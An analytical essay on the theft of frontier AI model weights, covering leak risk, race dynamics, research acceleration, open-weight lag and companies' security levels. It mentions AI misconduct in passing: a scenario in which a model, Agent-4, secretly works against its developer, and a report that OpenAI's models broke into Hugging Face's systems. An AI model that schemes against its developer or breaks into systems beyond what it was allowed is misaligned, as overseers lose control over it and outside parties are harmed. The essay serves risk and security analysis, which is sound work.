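A serious counterargument is that as models become more valuable, more people have reasons other than mass killing to steal them, and the copies may then pass from one holder to another until somebody publishes one. People also keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of existing models, so a copy that seems fairly harmless when it leaks may become more dangerous later.

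The risk depends first on who steals the weights. A state that stole a model to get ahead of its rivals would lose its advantage by sharing it, and might arm terrorists who are also hostile to that state, so it would probably guard its copy. But states sometimes fail to keep their secrets. The US National Security Agency had a secret hacking tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A frontier model's weights are harder to smuggle out because the file is much larger, but once someone has published them, others can pass them on in the same way.

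Anthropic also might not be able to shut down a stolen model once it was published. It could ask a website to remove the files, or a hosting company to stop running them, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Those people would not need to remove the safeguards themselves. Volunteers have already removed them from thousands of open-weight text models, and would surely do the same for a famous stolen one.

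The weak point of the argument is that a leak adds little once open-weight models can do the same things. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that these models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Suppose each state that holds a stolen copy has a 5 per cent chance per year of letting it leak. With three such states, the chance of at least one leak within three years is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. If we therefore count only the first year, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and with a single state it is 5 per cent.

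The 5 per cent is a guess. The true figure could be far lower for a careful intelligence agency, but it would be much higher for a criminal gang that sold copies to several buyers, and close to 100 per cent for an activist who stole the weights to publish them. Anthropic advises the industry to take precautions against opportunistic theft for a model at CB-1. That makes sense if the only worry is a would-be killer who steals the weights personally, but those precautions offer much less protection against a state that steals them for some other purpose and later loses control of its copy.

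## When would a theft change the race to more capable AI?

Stolen weights could also lead to a catastrophe that nobody intends. If a model can do most AI research, a rival who steals it can use it to build better models, and the developer loses some of its lead.

A lead matters for safety because it gives a developer spare time. A developer that is a year ahead can test a new model for months, or use half its chips for safety research, and still finish first. If a rival is close behind, doing either means risking second place. If both sides hurry, either might build a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, before anyone knows how to make it pursue the goals its developers intended (the *alignment* problem). The side that expects to lose might also attack the other's data centres. Some people argue that a theft could instead calm a race, because each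 side would know what the other has, but more people worry that it would speed the race up.

Safety research may also be harder to speed up than other AI research. A laboratory can quickly measure whether a change makes a model better at coding, but it is much harder to check that a model's goals are what they seem. AI researchers could therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that extremely dangerous abilities could emerge before guardrails and institutions are ready, even if AI improves without sudden jumps.

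### Seventeen months or five

In one thought experiment about the size of the loss, the leading company or country, X, has a model that can automate about 90 per cent of AI research. At full speed, X would need four months to train a much better model, and that model would need another four to produce something close to superintelligence. X's rival, Y, has a fifth of X's compute, so with the same model each step would take Y 20 months.

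Neither side knows these numbers exactly. X thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that each of its own steps will take between 2 and 8 months. It knows less about Y, so its 80 per cent range for each of Y's steps is wider, from 5 to 80 months.

Without the weights, Y would need about 18 months to build a model as good as X's, and X is fairly confident that Y would need at least 12. Adding the 5 months from the fast end of Y's range gives X 17 months before it has to worry about Y reaching superintelligence. X needs 8 months at full speed, or 16 if it gives half its compute to safety research, so it has time to do that research. It also has time to negotiate with Y and work out how each side could check what the other is doing.

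If Y steals the weights, X no longer has the 12 months and can count on only 5, which is less than it needs even at full speed. Y is just as frightened, because it thinks X might finish a step in as little as one month. Each could promise to use half its compute for safety, but neither could verify the other's promise.

The example contains a small error. Five months is the fast end of the range for one step, but Y needs two steps. If both went that fast, X could count on 10 months after a theft and 22 months without one. With or without this correction, X loses 12 months to the theft, because Y is saved the time it would have spent building the first model.

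### How likely is the rival to win?

On the central estimates, X finishes in 8 months and Y in 40, so X could stop work for two and a half years and still finish first. X is under pressure to hurry only because Y might be much faster than expected.

Suppose X expects to need 4 to 16 months for both steps together, and expects Y to need 10 to 160 months after a theft. We treat each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that half the central time is as likely as double, and assume that X's and Y's speeds are independent. The table gives rough estimates of the chance that Y finishes first, both if X goes at full speed and if X spends an extra eight months on safety.

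| | X at full speed | X adds eight months for safety |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, Y has a fifth of X's compute | Under 1% | About 1% |
| Theft, Y has a fifth of X's compute | 9% | 21% |
| Theft, Y has half of X's compute | 28% | 51% |

The extra eight months barely raise X's chance of losing if there is no theft, but they raise it by 12 percentage points after one. A theft therefore gives even a leader that is still the clear favourite a reason to skip them.

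The last row matters more. With half of X's compute, Y needs 8 months per step, or 16 in total. That leaves X only 8 months ahead on the central estimates, and if X spends those months on safety, it has an even chance of losing the race.

Y might be this fast even with a fifth of the compute, because research may not slow down in proportion to a shortage of chips. If having five times fewer chips made research only √5 (about 2.2) times slower, Y would need 18 months rather than 40. But AI research also needs a lot of compute for experiments, beyond what the AI researchers themselves run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. Stolen weights do not come with chips for experiments. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased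 Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, suggests that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips. That would reduce the compute needed to run the AI researchers, but it would do little for the experiments.

The table probably exaggerates Y's chances, because the two sides' speeds are not independent. If the steps to superintelligence turn out to be easy for Y, they will probably be easy for X too. If everything that makes X unsure of its own speed affects Y equally, Y's chance at full speed falls from 9 to 4 per cent with a fifth of X's compute, and from 28 to 23 per cent with half. So a theft by a rival with far fewer chips should worry X much less than a theft by a rival with half as many.

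How X responds also depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. If eight more months of safety work would cut the risk of a disastrous superintelligence by 20 percentage points but raise X's chance of losing by 12 points, the delay is worth it unless X thinks a victory for Y would be much worse than the disaster. Some governments might think losing is almost as bad as extinction, and they will hurry on fairly weak evidence that a rival is catching up.

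The whole argument assumes that X would have used its lead for safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic published some evidence on how much safety work developers do now. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) in a sample week in July went to safety. Anthropic cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research takes a lot of human time but few chips. Still, 6 per cent is far less than the half or more that X sets aside in the example. Developers do sometimes delay their work for safety, though. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A leader that would pause only after a visible accident loses less from a theft than one that planned to use a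 year for safety work.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a theft of this kind. In the scenario, the leading American AI company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

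In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits to steal a more capable model from the American company OpenBrain. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress, and keeps the model in-house. China steals it in February. OpenBrain detects the transfer, and the American government sends military and intelligence staff to strengthen the company's security. This protects later models, but China still has Agent-2. The American government also launches cyberattacks on China's DeepCent that do no serious damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

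Russia tries to steal Agent-2 as well, but it has waited too long and has not infiltrated the right places. Its spies regularly steal algorithmic insights, but Russia has no major AI project to use them in.

By August DeepCent is two months behind. It works at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has about 10 per cent of the world's compute, compared with 20 per cent for OpenBrain. This is the same ratio as in the last row of the table.

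The lost lead matters most in September. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and asks to shelve it until they understand why. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause could give China the lead because DeepCent is only two months behind. If DeepCent had still been six months behind, OpenBrain could have shelved Agent-4 for several months and stayed ahead.

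The theft is only one reason the gap is so small. Until August, a spy also passes OpenBrain's insights to China, including the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Perfect security for the weights alone would therefore have left OpenBrain with a longer lead, but perhaps not the full six months.

A common objection to the scenario is that China steals the weights only once. China has had people inside OpenBrain for years, and after succeeding in February it would surely try again. OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so a second theft would give China two of the three.

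One of the scenario's writers has agreed that a second theft was very plausible, and called the decision to leave it out a toss-up. The two main reasons were that OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft harder and slower, and that China was only two or three months behind, so it had less to gain. The first reason relies partly on the model's file size. Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of its fastest internet connections, so copying the model out would take more than three months. A researcher who commented on a draft has since become less confident in this defence, because developers have moved towards smaller models and a thief might be able to compress the weights.

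The second reason seems stronger, at least for the race. Stealing Agent-4 would have closed the two-month gap, but DeepCent would still have had half the compute and soon have fallen behind again. A second theft would also have created a different danger, because Agent-4's weights contain whatever goals its training gave it. DeepCent would have been running a model that was working against its developer, perhaps without the tests that made OpenBrain's safety team suspicious.

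A domestic rival could put more pressure on the leading company than the thief does. In another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors when China, more than six months behind, steals Agent-2. A company in that position can slow down for only about a month before losing its lead, whether or not China has its weights. The theft would still make it harder for the American companies to slow down together, since an agreement among them would not bind DeepCent.

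Although these scenarios are not evidence that events would go this way, *AI 2027* shows how a theft could do great harm without giving the thief the lead. In that scenario, China never overtakes OpenBrain in the months up to September, but OpenBrain no longer feels able to stop.

### Can models do this much research yet?

The thought experiment needs a model that can automate about 90 per cent of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a similar-sounding figure with a different meaning. According to Raj, the company rated its AI R&D on a scale of automation levels from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

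Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, whereas in February its share had been below 1 per cent. Over nine tenths of the work had reached at least AL3, but people still closely directed much of it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The ratings are also uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

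Even an accurate figure for the share of work would not be enough to work out how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If it did 90 per cent instantly, research would be ten times as fast. The last few tasks that need people can therefore limit how fast the whole process goes. The real speed-up could be higher than 1.35, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or lower, because people have to check what it does.

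According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less sure of its assessment than before. Axios reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic uses one of those models, which it calls Model 2, heavily inside the company and has no plans to release it, so a rival who wanted it for research would have to steal it.

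METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had already criticised the reasoning in part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That part concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low, and relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

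METR agreed with the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that this judgement does not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research *before* it can do all of it. This matters especially for theft because a model that doubles or triples the speed of a rival's research would be worth stealing even if the research still needed people.

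METR then made its own estimate in a study from November, for which Anthropic let it see internal data and interview staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR used Anthropic's own index of test results to estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

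METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in R&D. Its central estimate of the total increase in speed was 0.9, so AI would account for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's August statement that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. But Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period when AI was already helping somewhat.

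There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the published version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The redacted details are algorithmic insights, and he defended withholding them because they could help others go faster.

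*AI 2027* attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. Agent-1 doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, so it makes overall progress 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as fast. Agent-2 triples it, which makes overall progress twice as fast. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic in October 2026 falls between the two, close to Agent-2, the model that China steals in the story. The comparison is crude, and METR's full range runs from below Agent-1 to well above Agent-2. But it suggests that models worth stealing to speed up AI research may already exist or arrive soon.

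### Would the acceleration feed itself?

A theft would matter much more if AI research could keep accelerating without extra people or chips, because a few months' lead would then correspond to a larger and larger gap in capability. Cunningham and colleagues work out the conditions for this acceleration using *elasticities*. The elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1 per cent.

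In their basic model, better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. The direct effect is that each discovery can make the next one easier or harder to find. The indirect effect is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct elasticity + (elasticity of discovery to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to algorithms) > 1.

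Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct elasticity is 0.3 and the other two are 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, so progress slows down unless the developer adds people or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful for research and the 0.8 rises to 1.6, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates. A shortage of chips for experiments could bring the total back below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise R&D productivity by at least 15 per cent to meet the condition. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. That is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that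 it will cross soon. They also warn that AI might accelerate only in narrow skills such as optimising algorithms. A thief might then get a very good research assistant without getting much closer to superintelligence.

A thief can benefit even without a self-sustaining acceleration. If a rival's best model is ten points behind the stolen one, and each point raises productivity by 9 per cent, the theft makes the rival's R&D about 2.4 times as productive (1.09¹⁰). If the rival is only three points behind, the theft makes it about 1.3 times as productive. The 9 per cent estimate is rough, applying it this way adds more uncertainty, and a rival short of chips would gain less. Still, the calculation suggests that a state already close to the frontier, through its own work or through distillation, has much less to gain from stealing a research model than a state far behind.

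Outsiders may not know when models reach the level in the thought experiment. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. Spies inside a laboratory would have better information. The Cipher Brief's article warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American security officials do. The hackers would then know which model was worth protecting before the government did.

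## How long do exposed weights stay dangerous?

A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well after five years as on the first day, so a model that can help with something deadly can always help with it. But the exposure period does end. It can begin months before the public hears of the model, and it ends once the thief could have got an equally capable model without safeguards some other way, usually by downloading one.

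### From the first checkpoint to storage

Training a frontier model can take months, and the software regularly saves the weights to disk in case of a crash. Each saved version, called a *checkpoint*, is a complete set of weights that a thief could run. Early checkpoints are nearly useless, but a late one may be almost as capable as the finished model and less likely to refuse harmful requests, because developers usually train refusals towards the end. The company may not yet know how dangerous the model is, since much of the testing comes later.

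Next, the developer's own staff start using the model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, so the weights existed before most employees could use the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI was publicly discussing Astra as an unreleased model. It began to open access 27 days later, on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The weights had clearly existed for some time before 7 August.

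A model can be exposed to theft without being released, as Anthropic's Model 2 was. The Next Web notes that the risk report disclosing it came out on 14 August but covered the period to 15 July, so Anthropic's staff had probably been using the model for at least a month. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that they used it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release. There are therefore more models worth stealing than models on sale, and outsiders cannot tell how many there are.

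Internal use also gives people access to the least restricted versions of a model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that researchers who test a model often work with a helpful-only variant. A thief who takes that variant does not have to train the refusals away.

A developer may then release the model to a few customers, or to everyone with extra restrictions. Anthropic did both in June. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is less restricted. If they share the same weights, as Anthropic's description suggests, a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

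Releasing a model usually reduces what a theft adds, because outsiders can then distil the model or try to jailbreak it. Better safeguards protect the public, but they partly reverse this reduction by widening the difference between what an attacker can get from the developer's service and what they could get from a stolen copy. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

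The developer eventually retires the model but usually keeps the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models in significant internal use from then on, which should include Model 2. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

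Stored weights should be easier to protect than weights in use, since a company can keep them offline once customers no longer use the model. By then, most will also be hardly worth stealing. A company that fails soon after building a dangerous model is more worrying. Mowshowitz suggested in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (thezvi) that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights until they are safe to release.

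### How open-weight models end the exposure period

How soon an open-weight model can replace a stolen one depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The research group Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The six-month figure is a better guide to when an open-weight model can replace a stolen one.

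In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched frontier models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts this result less because it has few such simulations. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, which casts some doubt on whether the gap is closing.

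| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may well be longer. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. On private tests, they appear to be 8 to 10 months behind. Epoch AI also cannot score models that a company keeps to itself, such as Model 2.

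The estimates also compare today's open-weight models with older closed ones, whereas a thief's advantage depends on how long open-weight models will take to match the model just stolen. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150 on Epoch's index. GLM-5.1 fell just short of that in early April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release. A model that greatly improves on its predecessors may take longer to match. AISI says its result cannot be used to predict when open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

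The lag also varies from task to task. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, was far behind the leading American models when tested on turning Chrome browser flaws into working attacks. But Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that DeepSeek's model did nearly as well as a restricted OpenAI model at breaking into simulated networks. It met 73 per cent of the objectives, against 81 per cent for OpenAI's model, and each attempt cost $2 to $3 rather than $17 to $46.

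There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind the frontier on both biological and hacking tasks, and that the model refused none of the dangerous ones. An open-weight model that still refused such tasks, or whose developer had removed dangerous material from its training data, might not replace a stolen one.

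Suppose a developer releases a model U months after its weights become worth stealing, and open-weight models match it L months after its release. The exposure period is U + L months. A thief who takes the weights t months into that period gains U + L − t months of access before anyone can download an equally capable model. If U is one month and L is six, a thief gains seven months by stealing the weights on the first day and two months by stealing them at the end of the fifth month.

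For Astra, a lag of six to seven months from release would end the exposure period in March or April 2027. Model 2 has no release date, but Mowshowitz notes that it is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so open-weight models might match it fairly soon after they match Mythos 5. These estimates depend on companies like Z.ai and Moonshot continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, every closed model's exposure period would grow, even with no change in security.

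### What outlasts the lag

Some of the harm from a theft continues after the thief's advantage in access has gone.

The clearest case is a working weapon design, which a group could get from a stolen model and keep after everyone else had caught up. The theft would still have brought the attack forward by several months. If the group would otherwise have broken up or lost interest in that time, the attack might never have happened without the theft. A patient group that was only waiting for a good enough open-weight model would have got its design anyway, so the theft would only give it the design those months earlier.

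Hackers can keep access to a computer network for longer than the lag. In an attack that began in 2019, hackers who probably worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with software updates from the company SolarWinds. This gave them hidden access to the networks of 18,000 organisations, and they installed further malware in more than 200. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, cites an estimate that they had about 14 months of undetected access. Someone who used a stolen model to gain similar access in the last month of its exposure period could still be reading victims' emails a year after open-weight models had caught up.

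The SolarWinds hackers also controlled every intrusion by hand, which may partly explain why they exploited only about one in ninety of the organisations they could enter. A thief with a model that works by itself could exploit many more before the lag ended.

Stolen secrets also stay exposed, and AI that can break encryption may make this much worse. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that US officials disclosed in late 2026 that the two companies had software that could break some encryption standards. The US National Security Agency called the companies' discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that officials did not consider the risk immediate and widespread. If a stolen model could reproduce such a discovery, a state could use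 it to decrypt messages it had intercepted and stored years earlier. Switching to new encryption would protect only later messages.

A research head start also persists. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best closed and open-weight models. At roughly 9 per cent more research productivity per point, a laboratory that stole the best closed model would work about twice as fast as one with only the best open-weight model (1.09⁸ ≈ 2). In six months it would do a year's work. When open-weight models caught up, its rivals would speed up too, but the thief would still have the extra six months of results. A state that already had good models, or that had few chips, would gain less.

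### Does only the newest model matter?

In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a theft matters much if the developer is about to produce something better. He said it depends on the harm. If countries are competing for the most capable models, newness matters, though he thinks a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would have been. But he is most worried about someone using a model to do something terrible. A model that can help with that today can still help after its developer has built a better one.

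AISI's tests of two versions of Astra illustrate Nevo's point. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a simulated company network with strong defences in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. A thief who had only the older model would need about 27 more hours and $261 more, which would be unlikely to discourage anyone willing to steal it.

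The same tests also partly support the opposite view, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, never succeeded. A thief relying on a stolen model would have needed the newest one to succeed against a target this difficult. The simulation was easier than a real network in several ways, since nobody was watching for intruders, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Models may therefore take longer to succeed against real defences, but the change from failure to success could still come with a single new model.

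Nevo's argument is right about harms that need a fixed level of ability. A recipe for a known virus is just as deadly after a better model comes out, and a hospital with ten-year-old software is just as easy to attack. In these cases, theft stops adding harm once the attacker can freely use another model that is capable enough. The developer's next model does not have this effect if its safeguards work. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep guarding a dangerous model after its successor arrives, but it does not show that theft still adds harm once open-weight models have caught up.

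A stolen model's age matters more when the thief is competing with someone. A laboratory that steals a model to catch up in AI research gains little if the model is no better than its own. An old model may no longer help a spy agency attack well-defended companies, because the defenders have used a newer one to find and fix the flaws it can find. But a state far behind the frontier could still gain a great deal from a model that the leaders have already replaced.

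### What defenders can do with the lag

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While the most capable models are available only through their developers, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before everyone has a model that can find the same flaws.

Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to 13 large American firms in April. A post embedded in Mediafax's article summarises a study that compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. On that comparison, the 13 firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120 per cent, or roughly 36 extra per firm a month on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent. The second comparison is probably fairer, though Anthropic chose the participants, and firms that were already good at security may have benefited more. After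 a flaw is disclosed, somebody still has to write a fix and every affected organisation has to install it.

Suppose defenders take two months after a model's release to find and fix a flaw, and each month after that, 40 per cent of the organisations still vulnerable install the fix. Six months after release, 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, remain vulnerable. An attacker who has to wait six months for an open-weight model can use the flaw against only those organisations. A thief who has the weights after three months can use it against 60 per cent, and one who has them on the day of release can use it against all of them. The theft adds harm here because it gives defenders less time to prepare.

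Some organisations will be slow however much time they have. WannaCry hit organisations that had not installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue, published two months earlier. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can study the changes to find the flaw. Governments can waste the time too. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

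Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. An attacker may keep a *hidden foothold* (undetected access gained before the defences improved), and defenders have to search for it separately.

Six months is too short to prepare for other harms. Replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government systems takes years. A government could use six months to stockpile masks and improve its surveillance of disease, but it could not prepare a vaccine against a biological weapon that nobody had seen. Defenders also cannot prepare for a model they do not know about, so if a thief took one that its developer had never released or shared, the first sign of what it could do might be an attack.

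## How well are frontier weights protected at the end of 2026?

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's secret weights. Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, from the end of September 2026, still described known cases of weight theft as few. The closest cases are the two leaks that RAND counted, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both, the developer had given the weights to selected outsiders, and someone among them passed the files on. The leaks were discovered because the files appeared on the public internet.

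### Why the silence proves little

A thief who keeps the weights private leaves much less evidence, because copying them leaves the original in place. A company may not notice the copying for a long time, even when the thief is an ordinary employee. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software to a personal account. Google noticed only in late 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

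A developer that notices an intrusion may not tell anyone. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of unreleased models, lists a 2023 intrusion in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. The public learned of it from the press more than a year later.

AI companies sometimes learn of a breach from an outsider. The contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview had been able to reach the model for about two weeks before a tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's own monitoring had not caught them, but the company closed the hole within 90 minutes of the tip. The contractors took no weights, which are much better protected than a contractor's platform.

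The lack of publicly reported thefts should reassure us more if most thefts would become public. Suppose that, before looking at the record, we thought there was a 30 per cent chance that somebody had stolen a frontier model. If nine in ten thefts would become public, the lack of reports lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. If only two in ten would, the chance falls to about 26 per cent.

The first figure applies to an activist who wants to publish the weights or a gang that demands a ransom, and the second to an intelligence agency, which has good reason to keep a theft secret. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that no activist has stolen a frontier model, but very weak evidence that no state has.

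### What the reviews found

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a security level that should stop criminal gangs but not a state's best hackers. Its sources for the levels were two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reports. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies slightly higher, at roughly SL3.

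*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact grade, because a reviewer outside the company can read its policies and talk to people who know it but cannot check whether the controls work. However, the grade could be too high or too low, since an outsider misses hidden weaknesses as well as strengths.

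The objection weakens the main finding much less, because Anthropic has reached the same finding itself. Its August 2026 risk report says the company's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use new combinations of unknown flaws. It adds that no frontier developer can stop them yet. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this is better evidence than the anonymous account in the *Financial Times*.

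### What ASL-3 covers

Anthropic grades its protections by "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, which are separate from RAND's levels despite the similar names. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put ASL-3 into force in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One part of the standard makes the model harder to misuse through Anthropic's own service, and the other protects the weights. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had needed neither, but Anthropic began the work early because it expected a later model would need them.

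A blog post on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises its appendix on weight security. ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) and corporate spies, but not a state that uses a chain of *zero-days*, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Such a chain might use one flaw to get into an employee's browser, a second to take over her laptop and a third to get from the laptop into a server. The defender can't fix a flaw that only the attacker has found, so it has to rely on other barriers or notice the intruder's behaviour.

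The appendix lists ten of these barriers:

- limits on how fast data can leave the network
- approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights
- machines that run only programs on an approved list
- physical security keys for logging in
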